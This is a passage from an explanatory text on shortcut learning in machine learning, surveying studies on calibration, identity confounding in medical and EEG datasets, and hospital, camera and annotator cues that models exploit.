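This undermines the common safeguard of letting a model answer only when it is confident and passing the other cases to a person. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose. On sentence pairs, when the model answered only the half of all cases where its confidence was highest, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Results were mixed on the other three datasets, including a set of chest X-rays in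 which patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube or another device. Jones and colleagues point out that patients with fluid but no device matter most, because their illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

A model can use the absence of the cue in these X-rays, as it can with the fully altered CIFAR-10 categories. If devices are common among sick patients and rare among healthy ones, the model can treat an X-ray without a device as evidence of health.

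Boland and colleagues examined how confidence develops inside a network. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays after adding an artificial mark to every training X-ray that showed the condition. The mark was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. They then attached a linear probe to each intermediate layer and measured its confidence as the distance of its probability from 0.5, whether or not its answer was right.

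With all three marks, the network was more confident than one trained on unmarked pictures. The excess confidence was already extreme in the earliest layers with the noise, but became large only in later layers with the squares. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise is a low-level feature that needs little processing, whereas a network has to pick out a square from the rest of the picture.

The marks were equally common in both categories of test pictures, so they no longer helped. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was between 0.49 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence measurements combine pictures on which the mark was right with pictures on which it was wrong, so they don't show how confident the network was when the mark was wrong.

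Penalising high confidence in the intermediate layers raised the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.68. Training the network to match the layer-by-layer predictions of a second network, trained on a small set of unmarked pictures, raised it to between 0.69 and 0.76. Overconfidence in the intermediate layers may therefore contribute to the problem as well as result from it, but a penalty on confidence can't supply the information about the illness that unmarked pictures provide.

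### Calibration on a corrupted validation set

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Developers often choose a temperature after training to improve calibration on validation data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it.

If the validation data contain the same cue as the training data, temperature scaling can't detect the problem. When names are 99% reliable in both, a model that follows them with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the validation set, so the best temperature is 1.

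When names are perfectly reliable, a model that is 97% confident and always right looks underconfident, so the adjustment raises its confidence. Raising it to 99.9%, for example, improves the validation loss but nearly doubles the loss on data with uninformative names, from 1.77 to 3.45.

Even fitting the temperature on validation data with uninformative names would correct only the model's confidence. The best temperature would be so high that the model gave each label a probability close to 0.5, with a loss of about 0.69. The model would still give the answer the name indicates, because dividing all the scores by the same positive temperature doesn't change which score is highest.

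*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports results for models chosen using validation data that contained the same correlation as the training data. The models had high accuracy on the validation data, but in several cases their accuracy in the worst group on new data was below 10%.

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models on eight text-classification tasks and concluded that the better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcut words. But on a question-classification task, BERT relied on such words the most and had by far the worst calibration. Their method also counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, though most people would call it legitimate evidence of sentiment. The safer conclusion is that calibration error does not measure whether a model uses the right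 features.

Calibration can help when developers know the cue and have examples in which it fails. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) studied chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the training and validation data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of other patients. If half the patients have the condition, 75% of those with a drain have it, compared with 25% of those without a drain. Calibrating a model on such data builds this difference into its scores. On a test set where drains were unrelated to the diagnosis, the model overestimated the risk for patients with drains and underestimated it for the rest.

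The correction treats each group as if half its patients were sick. If π is the share of sick patients in a group, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − π) / π

For a patient with a drain and a score of 0.90, the odds fall from 9 to 3 and the score falls to 0.75. For a patient without a drain and a score of 0.60, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the score rises to 0.82. The second patient now ranks above the first. A single temperature for everyone could not reverse their order.

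Kina and Petersen fitted a separate calibration curve to each group, weighted so that both diagnoses counted equally. They tested the method on sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them. The AUC for these patients rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network still contained information about the illness. For patients whose drains agreed with the diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped. The test set had only 100 pictures, and the method requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain.

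The correction also requires both diagnoses in each group. If every sick patient in the data has a drain and no healthy patient does, π is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. The correction then multiplies the odds by zero in the first group and divides by zero in the second. The validation data can't provide a better estimate because they contain no healthy patients with drains or sick patients without them.

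## Does a medical model detect the illness or recognise the patient?

Medical datasets often contain many recordings of few people. A study of Parkinson's disease might record each of forty volunteers a hundred times, and all of a volunteer's recordings have the same diagnosis. If a model can identify the volunteer from a recording, it can give the right diagnosis without detecting any sign of illness.

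Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrated this with four people who always walk at the same speed:

| Walking speed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | healthy |
| 0.6 m/s | Parkinson's |
| 0.4 m/s | healthy |
| 0.2 m/s | Parkinson's |

Each person contributes ten records, and the model's only input is speed. A record-wise split assigns individual records to the training and test sets at random. If a test record shows 0.4 m/s, the training set contains other records from the same person, all at 0.4 m/s and all labelled healthy, so the model classifies it correctly. The same is true for the other three people, so accuracy is 100%.

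Suppose four people are ordered by walking speed and their diagnoses alternate, with the fastest healthy and the slowest ill. A subject-wise split puts all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set. Under this split, the rule that fast walkers are healthy is right for the fastest and slowest people but wrong for the two in between, so its accuracy is about 50%. A model that copies the diagnosis of the closest speed in the training set would get all four people wrong, because the person with the closest speed always has the opposite diagnosis. A record-wise split can put the same person's records in both sets, so the closest speed belongs to that person and the same model scores 100%.

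This problem is known as identity confounding. The patient's identity is a cue with 100% coverage and reliability, and a record-wise test set is a matched test set because it includes patients who are also in the training data. The cue doesn't help the model diagnose new patients, because no training record links their identities to a diagnosis.

### How far apart the two splits can be

Saeb and colleagues simulated patients to find out when the splits disagree. They calculated each feature of a record as

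0.5 · diagnosis + b · person + c · record + 0.1 · common

The diagnosis is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The other terms are random numbers. The person term is the same in all of one person's records, the record term changes with every record, and the common term is the same for everybody. The researchers generated 100 records per person for between 4 and 32 people, varied b and c, and trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

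With few people, making them differ more from each other (a larger b) sharply raised the subject-wise error. It did not raise the record-wise error, because the training set already contained records of nearly everyone. The researchers also tested the models on ten newly simulated people, and the error was close to the subject-wise estimate and far above the record-wise one. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as the number of people grew, since 32 people are harder to tell apart than 4. Hidayat's networks likewise relied less on backgrounds when there were more of them to memorise.

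Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 used record-wise splits. The record-wise studies had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the subject-wise studies. Other researchers cited both kinds about equally often.

The practice continued after this warning. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) surveyed 63 papers published since 2018 that used neural networks to detect disorders from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Such studies usually cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds. Most of the papers had put segments from the same person in both the training and test sets. In two experiments, on Alzheimer's disease and epileptic seizures, Brookshire and colleagues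 found that this strongly overestimates how well a network performs on new people.

The size of the overestimate depends on the model. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a study of 121 children, models using hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points when the researchers switched to a subject-wise split. A small convolutional network still scored 72.7%.

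Such a gap may not come entirely from recognising people. The studies in Saeb and colleagues' review differed in more than their splits. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) points out that, even within one dataset, changing the split also changes which examples the model is trained on and which it is tested on.

### An objection to subject-wise splitting

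Max Little, who reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper before publication, thought its advice was too simple. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents his objection, a second reviewer's view and a reply by Saeb's group.

Little starts from the standard theory of held-out testing, which requires training and test examples to be independent and to come from the same distribution. In his data on the speech of people with Parkinson's disease, each person's measurements clustered around different values, but successive measurements were almost uncorrelated. If the records are independent, a random record-wise split satisfies both conditions. A subject-wise split violates the second, because the person in the test set has a different distribution from the people in the training set. A low score may then be a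 sign of underfitting, because the training data lack part of the pattern the model needed to learn.

He also argues that changing the split doesn't remove the confound. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age instead of illness. It will then score well on new people from the same study, and people may trust the result because the researchers used the recommended split.

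Saeb's group replied that with a record-wise split and a small group of people, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose. A clinic needs to diagnose people the model has never encountered, and only a subject-wise split simulates that situation. They agreed that even this split can overestimate performance, since developers who keep adjusting a model after looking at its test results are indirectly fitting it to the test data.

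The disagreement depends on which future records the score is meant to describe. Little's argument works for new records of the same people. For new patients, the clinic will face the same mismatch he objects to, so a test should include it. Gaël Varoquaux, the second reviewer, likewise says that the intended use should determine the split. Researchers who want to predict how a known patient's illness will develop should train on earlier records and test on later ones, while those who want to know whether a model works at other hospitals should hold out whole hospitals. He also advises against testing on one person at a time and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

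Identity confounding can occur even when a person's records are independent of each other, as *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) demonstrates with synthetic data. Differences between people in the average or spread of their values are enough to cause it.

Little's point about age remains a practical concern. In Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's data, the patients were 73.9 years old on average and the comparison group 63.9. Testing a network only on people who weren't in its training data prevents it from recognising them, but it could still use signs of age to tell the two groups apart.

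### Shuffling diagnoses between people

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed a test that measures how much of a record-wise score could come from recognising people. It works as follows:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's records the same new diagnosis.
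3. Train a model on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score it on the test records, using the same shuffled diagnoses as the correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000 times, and collect the scores.

After shuffling, the diagnoses are unrelated to illness, so the model can't learn to detect it. But a person labelled as a patient in the training set has the same label in the test set, so the model can still predict the shuffled diagnoses by recognising people. The collected scores form the null distribution, which is the range of scores to expect when a model can learn identity but not disease.

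There are six ways to assign the diagnoses so that two of the four walkers are patients. The model that copies the diagnosis of the closest speed scores 100% with all six, so scoring 100% with the real diagnoses is no evidence that walking speed is related to Parkinson's disease.

In general, both the position of the null distribution and the position of the real score within it matter. With the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, the main cases are:

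| Centre of the null distribution | Score with the real diagnoses | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | Above nearly all shuffled scores | The model detects the disease, with little help from identity |
| Well above 0.5 | Among the shuffled scores | Identity can explain the score |
| Well above 0.5 | Above nearly all shuffled scores | The model uses identity and also detects the disease |

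The p-value for testing whether the model has learned something about the disease is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to three Parkinson's datasets and found strong identity confounding in all of them. For voice recordings that 22 men had made with their phones, the null distribution was centred at an AUC of 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses was in the middle of that distribution, so the model was mostly or entirely recognising the men by their voices. For a screen-tapping task, also with 22 men, the real score was in the upper tail, so the model had learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

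The null distributions moved closer to 0.5 as the groups grew, up to 240 men for voice and 290 for tapping. However, the smallest groups included only men with at least 100 recordings, while the largest included any man with at least 10. Having fewer recordings of each man probably also made recognition harder.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting with subject-wise splits, consistent with Little's alternative explanation, and they expect this underfitting to lessen as studies recruit more people. But underfitting can't explain why a model reaches an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses, where there is no disease pattern to learn.

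When the split is already subject-wise, the same kind of shuffling can also test whether a good score is just luck. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 20 to 80 people in which the features had no relation to the diagnosis. A statistical test that treated every stretch of recording as independent evidence gave a false positive in 70% to 80% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling the diagnoses between people and repeating the whole analysis after each shuffle reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 10%.

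The choice of model has to be repeated each time the diagnoses are shuffled. When Alve picked the best of eight models before shuffling the diagnoses, the rate of false findings was 24%, compared with 4% when the choice was part of each repetition. On real phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had a high depression score, the AUC was 0.636. With so few people, this result was compatible with chance, even though the data contained 1,938 stretches of recording.

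### Movement in autism and brain activity in relaxation

A dataset can contain a real sign of a condition even if a record-wise model relies on identity. For *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 hand movements of 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children. The children reached for a bottle to move it, pour from it or pass it to someone. The two groups were similar in age, sex, IQ and height, which rules out some of the confounds that worried Little.

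With a record-wise split, the model distinguished the groups with 100% accuracy, even when trained on only four children. A model trained to identify the child also scored 100%. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses between children, accuracy was still above chance in every shuffle and reached 100% in about 17% of them. The record-wise result is therefore no evidence that the model had learned anything about autism, and such evidence would be hard to detect when the score is already perfect.

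With a subject-wise split, accuracy was 75%, significantly above chance. Accuracy rose with the number of children in the training set, from chance with 4 or 10 to 61% with 20 and 75% with 39, so the model was learning something that the children in each group had in common. Accuracy was 83% on movements in which a child passed the bottle to someone.

As with the film reviews, validation data that contain the cue can also lead developers to choose a worse model. When Cavallo and colleagues chose their model's settings with record-wise validation, its accuracy on a new child was 58%, not significantly better than guessing. When they chose the settings with subject-wise validation, it was 75%.

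In *Region-Specific EEG Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using a Sliding-Window 2D CNN* (2026), the brain region that looked best depended on how researchers split the data. They randomly assigned 62 young men either to listen to a relaxation exercise or to recall lists such as the US states. They trained a separate network for each region of the head and each ten-second window of the recording, which they cut into fifth-of-a-second pieces. When they split the pieces randomly between training and testing, the occipital region at the back of the head looked best, with an average accuracy of 72.1% in windows that passed a threshold of 67%. When they tested the networks on each man after training them on the others, accuracy was 45.3% for the occipital region and 64.6% for the frontal region.

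The two occipital figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over 112 windows and the second comes from the best window alone. Wrobel, Wojcik and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that this window scored 80.3% in the first round and 76.6% when they retrained the network. For the same window, the drop to the second figure was therefore more than 30 points. They attribute the drop to rhythms at the back of the head that are stable within a person and differ between people.

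The frontal result may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best window for each region using data from all 62 men, including those they later tested it on. It is also unclear how much the networks detected hypnosis, since one group was relaxing and the other was trying to remember.

### One label per person or several

How much a person's identity reveals about the label depends on how much that person's labels vary. If all 40 of a person's records are labelled "Parkinson's", recognising the person is enough to get every label right. If 30 of another person's 40 records were made during a seizure, always answering "seizure" for that person is right 75% of the time. If only 20 were, identity alone is no better than guessing.

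Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, divide EEG tasks by whether a person's identity determines the label. In diagnosing conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, each person has one label, so identity perfectly predicts it in the training data. In seizure detection or emotion recognition, one person has several labels, so identity is not enough to predict them. These tasks are still difficult because the same state can look different in different people's EEG. Li, Yan and colleagues also note that networks rarely rely on identity alone, since they often do better than chance on new people.

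A record-wise score can be too high even when identity alone barely helps predict the outcome. Saeb and colleagues compared the two splits on phone recordings of 30 people who each performed six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Identity alone would predict the activity correctly only about one time in six. Yet the error was about 2% with a record-wise split and 7% to 9% with a subject-wise split. The model had probably learned how each of these people climbs stairs, which helps it classify their other records but not those of a stranger. According to *bioLeak* (2026), the risk is especially high when outcomes are stable within a person or when repeated measurements are taken close together in time.

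### What EEG foundation models encode

A foundation model learns from a large collection of unlabelled data, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined three such models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. For each stretch of EEG, these models produce a list of several hundred numbers, its features. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the variation in these features comes from differences between people:

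person's share = variation between people's averages / total variation

Even random numbers give a share above zero, because averages of a limited number of values differ by chance. The expected share is (people − 1) / (stretches − 1), or about 2% for 36 people and 1,707 stretches of EEG. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Dataset | Labels within one person | Person's share | Share for random numbers |
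|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | vary | 27–30% | 2.0% |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | vary | 31–39% | 0.8% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | fixed | 46–59% | 0.7% |
| Stressed or not | mostly fixed | 18–21% | 0.3% |

The shares are between 13 and 89 times what random numbers would give. These multiples are hard to compare across datasets, because the share expected by chance shrinks as researchers cut the recordings into more pieces. The task label accounted for at most 7% of the variation.

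Adapting the models to the tasks increased the person's share in every case, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label's share rose consistently only for arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, for which earlier research had established EEG signs that people share. When each person's diagnosis is fixed, anything that separates the diagnoses also separates the people, so part of the increase in the person's share could reflect the illness. But in the Alzheimer's data, the person's share rose by 23 to 34 points and the label's by less than 7.

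Some of this information comes from the background of the EEG signal, whose power declines at higher frequencies in a way characteristic of each person. Removing the background from the recordings made people harder to identify from the features of LaBraM and CBraMod, by 9 to 19 points, but made almost no difference for REVE.

Lin and colleagues then erased identity from the features. Their method finds the directions in which people's averages differ and removes them while changing the features as little as possible. A linear classifier could identify the right person 59% to 99.5% of the time before the erasure, and at most 5% of the time afterwards. The erasure was incomplete for REVE: a small neural network could still identify 56% of the people in the sleep data from its features.

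Erasing identity raised task accuracy by 6 to 12 points in the arithmetic data and by 4 to 27 points in three other datasets with established signs in the EEG, so differences between people can interfere with a task. In two datasets without such signs, erasing identity usually made the results worse.

This experiment is impossible for Alzheimer's disease. We can see why by considering a simpler operation, subtracting each person's average. In the arithmetic data, everyone was recorded both at rest and doing arithmetic, so the difference between the two remains after the subtraction. But in Saeb and colleagues' example, subtracting each walker's average speed leaves zero for all four, healthy or not. If a diagnosis never changes within a person, any difference between the average patient and the average healthy person is also a difference between people, so erasing all differences between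 people erases that one too.

A subject-wise score also can't show whether a model detects the disease. The foundation models classified new people in the Alzheimer's data with 75% to 81% accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses. They may have detected the disease, or some other stable trait that was more common among the patients in this group. More recordings of the same people would not show which. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to show independently that the features a model uses have a known physiological connection to the disease.

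An earlier evaluation on the stress data reported 90.5% accuracy with the same people in the training and test sets. That was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 67%. When no one appeared in both sets, the three foundation models scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing.

### A cue that survives the separation of people

In many studies of emotion recognition, people watch film clips while researchers record their EEG, and the label is the emotion the clip is supposed to evoke. Everyone watches the same clips, so knowing who the viewer is doesn't help predict the label, but knowing which clip was playing gives it exactly. A subject-wise split doesn't remove this cue, because the people in the test set watched the same clips as those in the training set.

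Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published networks on two collections of EEG recordings of people watching clips. A linear classifier using the networks' features could identify which clip a new person was watching 25% to 59% of the time, 6 to 15 times the rate expected by chance.

Recognising a clip's emotion would help narrow down which clip it was. To rule this out, the researchers sorted the clips into arbitrary groups, each with one clip for every emotion, so a network that recognised only emotions could not tell the groups apart. Classifiers using the networks' features were still 6 to 47 points better at identifying the group for clips from the training data than for new clips, so the features contained information about individual clips.

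Xu and Plataniotis then held out both people and clips from training. For comparison, they tested the same people on clips that had been in the training data. In separating positive from negative emotions, the best network scored 81.8% on familiar clips and 61.0% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

They repeated the procedure with shuffled training labels to check for bias, and found that it favoured the new clips by 5.4 points. The bias arose because the published method uses the test data to select the best stage of training, which inflates the score more when the test set is small. After correcting for this, they estimated the loss at 26.1 points. Across all the networks and tasks, the corrected loss ranged from 2 to 44 points.

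Xu and Plataniotis attribute the drop in accuracy to memorised clips. They regard it as a lower bound on the effect of memorisation, because the networks had already processed every clip during their initial training. Some of the drop might have another cause, since two sad films can affect the brain differently and a network might fail on a new one without having memorised the old one. In either case, the usual subject-wise score overstates how well these networks would recognise emotions evoked by anything other than the dataset's clips.

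## Can models recognise hospitals, cameras, annotators and datasets?

If no patient appears in both the training and test sets, a model can't score well by recognising patients, but the X-rays in both sets may still come from the same hospitals. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, a model can raise its score by recognising the hospital. The same can happen with the camera that took a picture, the person who wrote a question or the dataset that supplied an example. In each case, we need to find out whether a classifier can identify the source from the input and whether a model trained for the actual task uses that information.

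### Hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied both questions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

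The rates differ partly because the hospitals treated different kinds of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differ, because a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

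A convolutional network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of held-out X-rays from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.59% from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the cue. They suggest that scanning methods, image processing and file compression leave traces throughout the picture.

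Another network identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could use the department an X-ray came from as a cue for pneumonia.

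Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia models on data from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both to test whether the models use the hospital as a cue. The table gives the models' AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

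The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, although it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts. This is possible because the AUC compares X-rays with pneumonia to X-rays without it, and in the pooled set many of these pairs come from different hospitals. About 92% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it come from NIH. A model that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score has an AUC equal to the average of these two shares:

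(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model, which ignores the picture. The pooled score of 0.931 was therefore too optimistic. The network's score fell to 0.815 at Indiana, but that was still higher than either single-hospital network scored there, so the fall doesn't mean that training on both hospitals made the network worse at finding pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then varied only how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five samples, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and trained a network on each:

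| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on new patients from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. They did no better at Indiana, and probably worse, though the Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The improvement at the other two hospitals is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

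### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained models on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so the source completely revealed the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive examples came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negative examples came from the NIH data. Coverage and reliability were both 100%, so a model could classify every training image correctly by recognising which collection it came from.

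They also built a second dataset of X-rays, all from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out X-rays from the same dataset and poorly on the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second. Simpler models had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray.

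DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Putting the positive X-ray's marker on the negative one multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, while the reverse swap divided the odds for the positive X-ray by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one. Shoulders tended to appear higher in positive X-rays, and moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the X-ray multiplied the odds by about 700. These numbers come from individual X-rays, but maps of the regions that influenced the networks often highlighted markers and shoulders in other X-rays too.

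A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the cue also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays passed through the body in both datasets. If either cue correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, using it raises the external score too. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

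Collections of X-rays differ in how many such cues they contain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each check whether one property, such as sharpness, separates the positive X-rays from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. These checks can show that a cue is available, but not whether a particular diagnostic model uses it. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

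### Cameras and image processing

Photographs carry traces of the camera, its settings and later processing such as JPEG compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict camera or processing details from its output. With the best encoders, the classifier correctly identified which of six JPEG settings the researchers had used more than 80% of the time, even though people can hardly see the difference.

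Recognising the camera is harder to test because the subject of a picture can reveal it. Someone photographing birds, for example, is likely to use a long lens. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture and kept each photographer's pictures in only one part of the data. The classifier had to choose between nine manufacturers, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. It was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match pictures to captions, such as CLIP, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

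Another measure, semantic distraction, tests whether the traces affect what an encoder is for. The researchers classify a test picture by finding the labelled pictures whose encodings are most similar to its own. In one condition, labelled pictures of the right category have the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others have a different one. In the other condition, it is the wrong categories that share the test picture's setting. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, define the measure as

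distraction = |accuracy when the right category shares the setting − accuracy when the wrong categories share it|

If compression did not affect similarity, the two accuracies would be equal and the distraction would be zero. Ramos and colleagues found the largest effects in caption-trained encoders and the smallest in self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels or captions.

To test camera recognition, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the matching one from the other type of camera. All the encoders did worse when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. Encoders with almost perfect results could drop below 85%.

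Ramos and colleagues suspected that caption-trained encoders are sensitive to traces of image processing because their training rarely alters the pictures. Self-supervised training typically crops, recolours and blurs pictures, which damages the traces. When the researchers added random colour changes and blurring to the training of a CLIP-style encoder, its output revealed much less about processing. But SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, contained less information about JPEG compression even without such training, so the lack of alterations can't be the whole explanation.

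Stojnić and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. In a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a network that learns to recognise the lens can guess the subject better. To test this idea, they assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed each training picture with either its category's setting or a random one, and varied the probability that it received its category's setting.

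As this probability rose, the networks encoded more information about compression, and the distraction increased. Accuracy rose on test pictures compressed according to the same rule but fell on the original test pictures, especially when the correlation was strong. When the compression settings were completely random, a classifier could barely read them from the network's output. The classifier did better with a network trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that compression and category are already correlated in that dataset.

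The networks also became better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had correlated only compression with the categories. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel-level traces in general. The two explanations are compatible, because correlations in the data make these traces useful to learn, while altering the images during training makes them harder to use.

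### Annotators

Many language datasets consist of questions and answers written by paid workers, called annotators. A few of them often write most of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the consequences in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They trained the language model BERT on three datasets, with and without an identifier of the annotator in front of each example:

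| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing the annotator helped in all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The identifier may help the model interpret a person's habits. For instance, if one annotator tends to make the correct option the longest, that habit is useful only for that annotator's questions. The identifier doesn't give away the answer the way "Anna Keller" did in the film reviews, because each annotator writes examples with different answers.

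The experiment shows that knowing the annotator's identity is useful, but not that a model can infer it from the text. Geva and colleagues therefore trained BERT to recognise each dataset's five most productive annotators from their writing. Their measure was the F1 score, which falls from 1 as the model misses examples or raises false alarms. The score was between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the annotator who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for MNLI.

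Finally, they tested BERT on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data. They held out five groups of five annotators from each dataset and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it was lower for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

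Some annotators may just write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. This should make little difference if the questions were just hard. Accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MNLI. The models for the two smaller datasets had evidently relied on familiarity with individual annotators. MNLI has many more examples, spread more evenly among annotators, which may explain why its models showed little sign of this.

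### Faces in deepfake detection

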